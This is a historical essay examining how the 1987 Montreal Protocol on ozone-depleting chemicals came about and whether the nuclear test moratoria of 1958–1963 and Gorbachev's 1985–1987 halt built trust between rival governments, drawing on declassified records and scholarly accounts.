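Twenty-four governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and according to Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, they included the producers of two-thirds of the world's CFCs. The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds for fire extinguishers. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy, sets out the main terms:

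- Each party would hold its production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut them to 80% of that level by July 1993, and cut them to 50% by July 1998.
- It would hold halons at their 1986 level from 1992.
- It would stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later it would also refuse goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.
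- Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay compliance for ten years.

The limit on both production and consumption was a compromise. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, while the EC wanted to limit only production. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, told ADST that the EC exported about 40% of its output. The EC could therefore have met a production limit by exporting less, without reducing supply to its own customers. By McDonald's figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, the exported share was nearer 30%, which would still have left the EC a lot of room to do this.

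Reinstein recalled that he and an old friend at the European Commission settled the question over dinner. Neither was authorized to propose a limit on both, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. The EC agreed fairly easily, but the EPA resisted until the final week in Montreal. Reinstein also remembered personal hostility between Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the EC's top environmental official. The two sides signed a strong treaty even though people in both delegations doubted the other side's motives.

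### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was vanishing every southern spring. NASA satellite data confirmed the finding by August, and by October the loss was nearly 60%. Atmospheric models had predicted a gradual thinning over many decades, and nobody had expected a loss so large or so early.

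When governments signed the treaty, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, although the hole is the obvious explanation for the treaty because the deadlock broke soon after its discovery. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a fierce scientific argument over whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible. Almost immediately after the signing, scientists using research aircraft found strong evidence that chlorine compounds were to blame. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the northern hemisphere was losing ozone too.

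Historians and participants disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Militello, following Benedick and the economist Scott Barrett, considers its effect on the negotiations negligible. Reinstein called it one of the big events affecting them, and Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, though not yet a scientific one. These views can be reconciled, because negotiators could leave the hole out of their calculations while newspapers and legislators could still worry about it, and the negotiators needed the legislators' support.

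Scientists also influenced governments directly. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) draws on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi to trace an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem. Its members supplied information, persuaded individuals and took up positions where they could shape decisions. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), a workshop that Benedick held at Leesburg, Virginia, helped convince sceptical American companies that the threat was real.

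Haas thinks the network's most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide. So even in his account, which centers on scientific persuasion, some of Europe's shift came from American pressure.

### DuPont changes sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the ozone models because CFC production was rising. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone losses in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice to limit output to its existing level. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby that industry had set up in 1980 to fight further regulation, endorsed international limits. DuPont announced its own change of policy immediately afterwards.

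Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this largely to money. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the engineering skill to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs stayed on the market, so only governments could create demand for the substitutes.

Profit better explains why DuPont stopped resisting than why the treaty had the terms it did. The company wanted twenty or thirty years for the transition, and it still said publicly that the science justified a limit on production but no immediate reduction. It accepted a 50% cut because it expected harsher rules from American regulators. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that politics, science and profit were all necessary.

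### What the White House economists calculated

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) attributes the treaty's success partly to American self-interest, which officials had measured in a purely domestic cost-benefit analysis. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), includes that analysis. In May 1987 the President's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. It put the benefits of the first stage at roughly a hundred times the costs.

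The economic analysis came six months after the State Department proposed, in November 1986, a freeze followed by much deeper cuts. Economists therefore could not have inspired the policy, but they helped to save it. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments were trying to weaken the American position, and the Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical of regulation, opposed them. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The Archive still considers the reason for his decision something of a mystery, though Benedick credited Shultz.

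Sunstein notes that unilateral action on ozone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States, and the ratio helps show why. American plants made about a third of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the main manufacturers reported in 1986. As a crude estimate, if cutting alone had secured only a third of the benefit at the same cost, the ratio would still have been about 33 to 1, though foreign producers might have lowered it by expanding to fill the gap. A government that expects such a return has a good reason to restrain itself whatever its rivals do. Its restraint is therefore good evidence that it believes in the danger, but poor evidence that it would make a sacrifice for the common good.

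Such a government also has a problem, because its rivals can enjoy the benefit and keep selling. American lawmakers had a remedy in mind.

### Courts, Congress and trade

The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to propose controls on anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health, even without proof that harm had occurred. When the EPA told Congress in 1983 that it had no immediate plans for new rules, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the agency's 1980 outline of wider controls had amounted to a finding of danger, which obliged it to act. In the settlement, the EPA agreed to propose regulations or justify doing nothing by 1 May 1987. The deadline later moved to 1 December, eleven weeks after the Montreal conference met.

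Meanwhile, senators were considering two bills to phase out 95% of CFCs, and Congress was drafting trade restrictions against countries that did not accept similar limits. In May 1987 Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether his bills had helped the negotiations. Benedick said yes, but he needed the Senate to approve the treaty and could hardly have said no. The State Department's private warnings are more convincing. Officials told colleagues that abandoning the American position would bring an "embarrassing loss of international credibility" and "unilateral U.S. controls", which would hurt American industry while its competitors faced no such controls.

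Tighter American rules could look attractive in Europe. According to Militello, Washington would have to adopt them if the talks failed, and that would strengthen the EC's competitive position. European producers had gained customers this way after 1978 and could reasonably hope to do so again. The threat of more American restraint therefore gave them a reason to let the talks fail, unless trade measures put their access to the American market at risk.

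The evidence that this threat moved the EC is mostly indirect. Reinstein described the treaty's own trade article as a message to countries such as South Korea, which had stayed away from the talks, that they would not profit from remaining outside. But the White House (1987) had a broader aim. In its 25 June instructions to the delegation, it called for trade rules to ensure that participation did not disadvantage American industry "in any way". The parties never had to apply the restrictions, because every country eventually joined.

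### Divisions in Europe

EC countries disagreed about ozone controls, so Americans had no single view to change. Haas explains that the past, present and next holders of the EC's rotating chair formed a committee that drew up the EC's first position on ozone. Britain, which opposed strong controls, had held the chair in the second half of 1986, so it stayed on the committee until June 1987. From July the members were Belgium, Denmark and West Germany. Without Britain the committee could support stricter limits, though Britain could still block them in the full council, which worked by consensus.

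West Germany was the most important of the three because it had a large chemical industry. In May 1987 *Nature* ran a report headlined "West Germany Strives Toward CFC Elimination by 2000". German environmentalists had become prominent enough for Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow who opposed deep cuts, to complain that February that the Reagan administration might find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party". Two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, the German government was under pressure from its voters, and it plausibly helped shift the EC's position. The State Department tried to increase that pressure by encouraging American environmental groups to get their European and Japanese counterparts to lobby their own governments.

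West Germany declined to follow the American aerosol ban in 1978, when it was new, so the ban seems unlikely to have changed German minds nine years later. But the declassified records are American, and they contain much more evidence about why Washington pressed for the treaty than about why the Europeans gave way.

### What the 1978 ban contributed

The aerosol ban could have helped bring about the Protocol by encouraging substitutes for CFCs. It did encourage them in spray cans, but the propane and butane used there are too flammable for most refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont had dropped its search for other replacements by the early 1980s and resumed it when it expected limits on total production.

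The ban may even have slowed further regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe write that public and press interest waned so much once CFCs had gone from American sprays that industry hardly needed its new lobby to hold off further rules. People who had given up their aerosol deodorants could easily think they had solved the problem. A rival could learn little about sincerity from any of this, since a government may simply want the new business.

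American negotiators could also cite the ban as action their country had already taken. When the United States joined the Toronto Group in late 1983, the group's members held up American industry as an example to follow. The EC's producers argued instead that restrictive laws had cost American firms money. They could accept that Americans believed in the danger and still conclude that the ban was a bad bargain.

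In Reagan's instructions of June 1987 the ban appears once. The delegation "need not seek a system of credits" for the emissions it had prevented. This concession was worth something, because the choice of 1986 as the base year favoured countries that had done nothing earlier. McDonald's figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12 show how much easier Europe's task was:

| EC, 1986 | Tonnes | After ending all aerosol use |
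|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 136,248 | 0 |
| Other uses within the EC | 123,002 | 123,002 |
| Total consumption | 259,250 | 123,002 (a 53% cut) |
| Production, including for export | 371,795 | 235,547 (a 37% cut) |

The EC could have met the 1998 limit on consumption of these two compounds just by ending CFC sprays, if its other uses had not grown. The production limit was harder to meet, because the EC would also have had to export less. The United States had already made this easy cut, so it had to find its reductions in cooling, foam and solvents from the start.

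By accepting these terms, the United States gave better evidence of its willingness to accept economic losses than it had with the aerosol ban, because consumers were already abandoning CFC aerosols. A suspicious European could still object that cooling and foam were the uses for which DuPont hoped to sell its expensive new chemicals. The same rule could hurt American refrigerator makers while benefiting DuPont.

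European aerosol makers eventually followed the American example. After the Protocol, their federation agreed with the EC to cut CFC use by 90% by the end of 1990. By then the treaty required large reductions, and cutting CFCs from sprays was the cheapest way to make them. The makers had waited more than ten years, which makes it doubtful that the ban had persuaded them American fears were justified.

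The ban probably contributed most by giving American industry a reason to want a treaty. American producers had lost customers whom their European competitors kept, and they did not want this to happen again with refrigerants. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the Protocol depended partly on assurances from American officials that European producers could not gain an advantage from its terms. That support mattered in Washington, where Hodel's allies were arguing that controls would damage the economy. But it gave Europeans no reason to trust American motives, since DuPont was concerned about its market share.

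### Was Washington exporting its own rules?

Militello argues that the Protocol was a way to impose on the rest of the world a level of protection that Americans already had. He describes two groups of nationalists in Reagan's Washington. Those in the New Deal tradition wanted to spread American regulation abroad, partly so that American firms would not face costs that foreign firms escaped. The others wanted less regulation and distrusted international bodies. In his account, the first group prevailed at Montreal but then lost influence.

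This fits the years before 1985 well, when the Americans wanted the whole world to adopt their aerosol ban, but it fits the final treaty much less well. In 1986 the administration dropped the idea of banning particular products and proposed a limit on total emissions, leaving the market to decide which uses to end. At home, the United States had neither such a limit nor a freeze on halons. The EPA introduced both in the regulations that put the Protocol into effect, which it issued in August 1988, almost a year after the signing.

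Militello also contrasts American law, which allowed officials to ban a chemical before scientists agreed, with European law, which he says required certainty. This overstates the difference, because the EC restricted CFCs in 1980 as a precaution, when its own advisers thought the science unsettled. His claim that American CFC production fell by 95% after the ban cannot be right either, since about half of that production had never gone into sprays.

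A narrower version of his argument is stronger. American officials were promoting abroad the rules they expected to have at home. The lawsuit and the Senate bills made stricter domestic controls likely, and industry preferred a moderate treaty that also bound its competitors over a severe law that bound only American companies. Other governments could take this as a sign that Americans were serious about the danger, or only that they wanted other countries to face similar rules.

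### A Protocol without the ban

If the agencies had withdrawn their rule in 1978 and left sprays to consumers and the states, American aerosol use would still have fallen, as it had since 1973, though probably by less. British scientists would still have found the ozone hole, and the Council of Economic Advisers would still have weighed many deaths against a modest cost. The environmental group's lawsuit would have had the same legal basis, because it rested on the Clean Air Act, while the EPA had used the Toxic Substances Control Act for its part of the ban. The Senate could have threatened trade restrictions just as easily.

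DuPont's behaviour without the American aerosol ban is harder to predict. With more of its spray business intact, it would have had higher profits from CFCs and less of a grievance against ICI, and so less reason to seek a treaty. But it could also have met the first reductions cheaply by giving up sprays, as the Europeans could, which would have made a treaty easier to accept. In the talks of 1982 to 1985, the Toronto Group, which formed around limits on sprays, would have lacked the example of its largest member. But negotiators might also have avoided three years of argument over whose existing law should become the treaty.

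Without the aerosol ban, governments would most likely have reached a similar agreement at about the same time or a few years later, since the pressures that broke the deadlock after 1985 owed little to the ban. This is a guess about a single case, and the main reason to doubt it is the uncertainty over DuPont. It is more likely that the ban limited the damage in the meantime. The main manufacturers' output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to less than 600,000 in 1982, before climbing back to 806,476 in 1987. Much of that fall came from the decline in American spray cans containing CFCs, and the chlorine those cans would have released would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades, regardless of the agreement in Montreal.

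## Did the test moratoria of 1958–1963 build trust between Washington and Moscow?

The American ban on CFC sprays put sales at risk. A state that stops testing nuclear weapons takes a greater risk, because an enemy may use the pause to catch up or pull ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union still stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and neither resumed for almost three years. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere unless other states did, and the two countries signed a treaty within two months.

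Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of 65 declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Radioactive fallout from these tests alarmed people around the world, especially after an American hydrogen bomb in 1954 exploded with nearly twice the expected force and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In May 1954, President Eisenhower told his advisers that a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", since everybody seemed to think Americans were warmongers. American officials therefore knew from their own discussions that a government might stop testing to improve its image. Because the documents are American, they show Washington's private opinion of Moscow much better than Moscow's opinion of Washington.

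### A halt announced just after a test series

On 31 March 1958, days after completing its largest test series yet, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called this "peculiar". He complained that Moscow had promised in bold headlines not to test again, but had added in small type that it might do so if the United States went ahead with its long-announced series.

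The complaint was fair, because a country that has just finished a large test series has results to study and loses little by pausing. Even a government with no interest in a ban could have declared such a pause. The timing also meant the Americans had to cancel their own tests or take the blame for ending the halt. They set off 35 explosions in the Marshall Islands between April and August.

In private, American officials took Soviet interest in a ban more seriously. Philip Farley, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, wrote on 28 March for himself and two colleagues that the Soviets probably saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much themselves. A ban would also help them refuse Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. Farley thus accepted that Moscow sincerely wanted a ban, but his explanation gave Washington no reason to think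 Moscow less hostile.

The Soviet halt influenced the United States mainly through American allies and world opinion. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a panel of advisers in April that the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain if it refused any arms control. He asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had also just reported that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapons. Eisenhower also saw a halt as an alternative to an endless arms race. When Lewis Strauss, the former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected to a halt, the president replied that the commission offered no other prospect.

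Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. The next day Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. He would renew the halt yearly if an inspection system was working and governments were making progress on larger disarmament measures. Britain joined after the Americans agreed to share weapons design information with it.

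Eisenhower proposed 31 October as the date for opening talks, which left ten weeks for further tests. All three governments used the time. The Americans ran a series in Nevada until 30 October, and the Soviets, who had abandoned their own halt, tested intensively in the Arctic from late September. The Soviets exploded two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened.

Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". The Soviets did not test again until 1961. Eisenhower's restraint cannot have caused them to stop, since their last test came four days before his statement, but it meant that they could join a halt the United States was already observing.

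Dulles was already pessimistic. Time magazine reported his account of a theory among Western experts that the Soviets had lost interest in a ban because the Geneva discussions had shown them how far behind they were. He was wrong about what they would do next, though the theory fits what they did three years later.

### No inspectors and a dispute about earthquakes

The three governments had signed no agreement, and each could end the halt at any time. Time reported that in 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt from the end of October to the end of December, over objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. That autumn Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, publicly called for new tests, perhaps underground.

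On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first and continue weapons research in the laboratories. Vice-President Richard Nixon had concluded earlier that month that the government could hardly start testing when Eisenhower had just made a goodwill tour and was preparing for a summit. Diplomatic embarrassment was now the main restraint on the Americans. It tied their hands only weakly, because it would disappear if relations got worse anyway or the other side tested first.

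The negotiators spent most of their time on how to detect small underground tests. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris and sound waves that distant instruments can pick up. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. The Geneva scientists had estimated that their network would identify 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They had to base this estimate largely on a single underground explosion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*, a State Department record from December 1959.

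Data from the Nevada tests of October 1958 seemed to show that many more Soviet earthquakes than American analysts had thought would look like explosions. The White House published the finding in January 1959. Dulles saw that the Soviets would regard the reversal as "a breach of faith", and they did call it a diversion. The Air Force had in fact greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets rightly challenged the figures, but the Americans kept the work so secret that they took several years to find their mistake.

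Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in an enormous cavern. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told the president that a 100-kiloton explosion muffled this way might shake the ground no more than an ordinary half-kiloton one. To have a good chance of catching small tests, inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites a year. Another scientist calculated that even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, which a government adviser thought almost impossible to build. Eisenhower still concluded that nobody could police underground tests.

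The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets first demanded a veto over these visits. They gave that up, and the two sides then argued over the number:

| | Inspections a year the US and Britain wanted | Inspections a year the Soviets would accept |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
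| July 1963 | Both sides dropped the question | None |

Inspections were supposed to make trust less necessary, but they also created suspicion. Eisenhower valued them partly because they would put "qualified observers" inside a closed country. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in 1963 that Western scientists wanted inspections in order to bring in spies, and Burr and Montford think he was not completely wrong. Even if he never meant to cheat, he had something to hide, because inspectors, he wrote in his memoirs, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Americans could easily mistake this secrecy for a plan to test in secret.

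France did not join the halt. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had carried out three more tests by April 1961. The Soviets could object that a member of the Western alliance was still testing while they were not.

Even so, the negotiators came close to a treaty in early 1960. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would have suspended while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

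### September 1961

When Kennedy took office in 1961, he was unenthusiastic about testing because he expected a very bad reaction abroad. In April his intelligence chief told him that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck. In May Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pressed for new tests, and officials argued that the country should not stand still when it did not know what others would do. Relations then worsened over West Berlin, which Khrushchev was trying to remove from Western control. By the end of July Kennedy had ordered preparations for tests in 1962 or later, and in early August he told his National Security Council that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon".

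The Soviets announced on 31 August 1961 that they would resume testing and exploded a bomb the next day, ending a pause of almost 34 months. Burr and Montford write that by resuming first, the Soviets solved the White House's political problem. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each side would monitor with its own instruments. Within two days the Soviets had carried out their third test, and Khrushchev formally rejected the proposal on 9 September. On 30 October, despite a plea from the UN General Assembly, they exploded a 50-megaton bomb whose flash was visible 1,000 kilometres away.

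Kennedy resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961 and atmospheric testing in April 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as all three nuclear powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the halt.

Kennedy took the resumption personally. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, and he saw the third test as a contemptuous answer to his offer. His officials looked for military reasons, and in mid-September State Department and Pentagon planners listed smaller warheads, missile defences and a trigger for a giant bomb. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviets wanted warheads that needed less material for the same explosive force.

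Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat at the UN, gave an American counterpart a similar explanation. He said Moscow was responding to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced American weapons programme, and that the United States had tested over a hundred times and the Soviet Union only 70. The true American figure was closer to 200. Usatchev was defending his government, but Bethe's panel had also told Eisenhower in 1958 that a ban would keep the United States ahead. Washington could easily accept a halt that preserved its lead, but that lead gave Moscow a reason to break the halt. Bidgood and Revill, using later cases, advise states that hope for reciprocation to restrain themselves when their rivals are at a similar stage of modernization, which the Soviets were not in 1958.

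The Soviets could not have resumed testing with so large a series without preparing for it while their diplomats were still talking in Geneva. This did not prove that their halt had been a trick from the start. Khrushchev, like Kennedy, was under pressure from his military to test, and both governments had attached conditions to their promises. But Americans learned that they could infer little from a halt in explosions about whether the Soviets were preparing to test again.

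American officials applied this lesson to themselves. To win over the military and the weapons laboratories, the Atomic Energy Commission drew up plans in February 1963 to stay ready to test if a treaty failed. After the treaty, it kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. Congress ended this programme only in 1993, after it had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Officials in the Reagan administration still had the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 in mind when Gorbachev stopped testing in 1985.

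### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty

In October 1962 the two powers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. At the end of the year Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections a year. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would settle for two to four. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him. When the Americans kept asking for eight to ten, Khrushchev could believe that they had gone back on their word. Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiators to accept five, so the two sides were only two inspections a year apart, though they still disagreed about how inspections would work. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

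Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept exchanging secret letters, and in the spring they agreed that senior negotiators would meet in Moscow. Kennedy (1963) announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be the first to resume, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Kennedy said the pledge was meant to show American good faith. He added that it was no substitute for a binding treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* records.

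The United States gave up little by making the pledge. Neither power had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, and the Americans could go on testing underground. McNamara had advised Kennedy the year before that a ban limited to the atmosphere would allow this without worry about Soviet cheating. The pledge did carry some political risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that American superiority depended on testing in every environment, and the *Columbus Dispatch* called the speech an "appeasement cue". By Bowen's standard, under which leaders persuade by defying a powerful group at home, the pledge was a modest signal.

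On 26 July Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Moscow, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. But the two sides had already initialled the treaty, and Khrushchev had reason to flatter his guest. A CIA report written the day after the speech is less open to that objection. It described a Soviet official at an international organization who thought the speech had improved the chances of a test ban. But the official also thought the two sides could easily settle the inspection problem, which they never did.

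Khrushchev's conduct is better evidence. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 he turned down American proposals for a ban limited to the atmosphere. The Soviets proposed a similar ban in November 1961, but only if all sides also suspended underground tests indefinitely. On 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev called publicly for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also accused the West of using inspections for spying, and linked the ban to a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. The negotiators met on 15 July, put the pact aside and agreed on a text in ten days.

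The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The US Senate insisted on such a clause and approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### Did small steps produce the treaty?

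The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the moratoria had done much to build trust. His article "The Kennedy Experiment" treated the thaw of 1963 as a trial of the kind of graduated initiatives that Osgood had proposed. Matthew Bunn agrees in his Belfer Center article, and writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. According to Bunn, the testing pledge led directly to the treaty, and the two governments also made matching cuts in defence budgets, production of bomb material and front-line troops in Central Europe.

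The pledge cannot have produced the Moscow talks, since Kennedy announced both in the same speech. At most, it changed what Khrushchev was willing to accept in the negotiations. The strongest evidence for Etzioni's reading is Khrushchev's decision to let underground testing continue. This was a real concession because, according to the former American arms negotiator Goodby, Moscow expected the United States and Britain to have a technical advantage in underground tests.

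Other explanations for the treaty account for some of this. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to cut the cost of the arms race. Fear of war surely made both leaders keener to agree. But the crisis ended in October 1962, the January talks failed, and Khrushchev refused any concession in March, so the crisis does not explain why he changed his position in the summer.

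Better monitoring had removed one obstacle, since neither side needed the other's permission to detect an atmospheric test. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost at once. Satellites contributed less, because the first ones designed to detect nuclear explosions in space were launched in October 1963, after the signing. By 1962, American seismic research had shown that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for underground tests than analysts had feared, but the Soviets took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary. Monitoring made a limited treaty possible without inspectors, but it had already been good enough in 1961, when Khrushchev rejected such a treaty.

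The quarrel with China fits the timing better, since Soviet and Chinese leaders were arguing bitterly in Moscow during the same weeks in July. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate on a test ban. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested its first bomb. Khrushchev could have signed for this reason alone, even if he thought Kennedy entirely insincere.

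Kennedy's speech probably helped Khrushchev choose a limited treaty that summer by making it easier to present a deal with the Americans as a success. The letters before it may have mattered as much, since he learned privately that the offer was serious before he heard it in public. But the treaty is poor evidence that either side had come to trust the other. It left out underground tests, the one subject on which they needed trust, and the Joint Chiefs supported it only on condition that the United States kept testing underground, improved its monitoring and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests.

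The thaw had stalled by the autumn. Etzioni blamed this partly on the thaw's own success, which had raised hopes for further agreements too high. He also cited West German objections and Kennedy's reluctance to make more concessions in the year before an election. Most of the gestures had been easy to reverse. Bunn replies that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson. Underground testing became routine for both powers, and France and China refused to sign the test ban treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France conducted atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s.

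## Why did Washington dismiss Gorbachev's testing moratorium of 1985–1987?

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers conducted them for the next two decades. In the 1970s they negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which covered blasts for civil purposes such as excavation. The United States had ratified neither when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and each government suspected the other of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit.

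On 28 July 1985 Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States joined it. In January 1986 Gorbachev extended it as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. In March he promised not to test until the next American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States kept testing, but he renewed the halt in May and August 1986 and again in January 1987. It ended after a US test in February 1987. According to Bidgood and Revill, the Soviet Union had gone 19 months without testing, while the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

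Gorbachev did much of what Osgood had recommended. He announced the moratorium, invited the United States to respond, and continued for a long time when it did not. This made the moratorium a fair test of whether a country can convince a rival by persisting without reward.

### A refusal older than the offer

Washington had refused a moratorium before Gorbachev offered one. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* describes a letter of 31 December 1984 in which John Chain, a State Department official, rejected a halt suggested by the Center for Defense Information, a private research group. Chain wrote that the United States favoured a complete ban in the long term but doubted that anyone could verify it, and that testing helped keep the American deterrent credible.

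The group then wrote to Moscow. In April 1985 the Soviets replied that they would stop testing on 6 August if the other nuclear powers did too. Gorbachev repeated the offer in an interview in May, and on 10 June he proposed a joint halt in a private letter to Reagan. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, Shultz wrote that at first glance the letter contained nothing "particularly new".

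The July letter was new in that the Soviets would now stop testing whether or not anyone else did. But Washington's two main objections did not depend on who stopped first. An official could have believed Gorbachev would keep his word and still answered as Chain did.

### What officials told one another

American officials called the halt propaganda in private as well as in public. The US embassy in Moscow cabled on 30 July that it appeared to be a "public relations effort". The cable is in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* folder, from the papers of Jack Matlock, the chief Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff. The diplomats noted that the announcement came a week before the Hiroshima anniversary and a month before a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where Moscow could cite the halt as proof that it was disarming.

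American officials also saw the moratorium as the latest in a series of Soviet gestures. Leonid Brezhnev had promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Yuri Andropov had stopped launching anti-satellite weapons in 1983, and Gorbachev had announced a freeze on medium-range missiles in the spring of 1985. Osgood hoped the effect of such steps would accumulate, but the embassy saw them as a repeated habit and learned little new from the fourth.

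Reagan's diary suggests that he too saw the halt largely as a propaganda exercise, and Bidgood and Revill quote the phrase "grandstand call" from a memorandum that his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, sent him on 13 August. McFarlane's staff nevertheless drafted a memorandum for him to send to Reagan, now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)* folder, that recommended offering Gorbachev confidential talks on testing. If Gorbachev was serious, the talks might resolve the dispute over verification. If he refused, the American "public posture" would be stronger. American officials thus judged their own reply partly by how it would look, as they accused Gorbachev of doing.

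### The memory of 1961

Matlock recalled in his memoirs that many in the administration remembered how Nikita Khrushchev had abruptly resumed testing after a three-year halt, and were determined "never to be taken in again". The State Department instructed its embassies to say that the Soviets had used that halt to prepare secretly for the largest test series ever. The White House repeated the charge in a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985). It did not mention that, 20 months before the Soviets resumed testing, Eisenhower had declared the United States free to do so.

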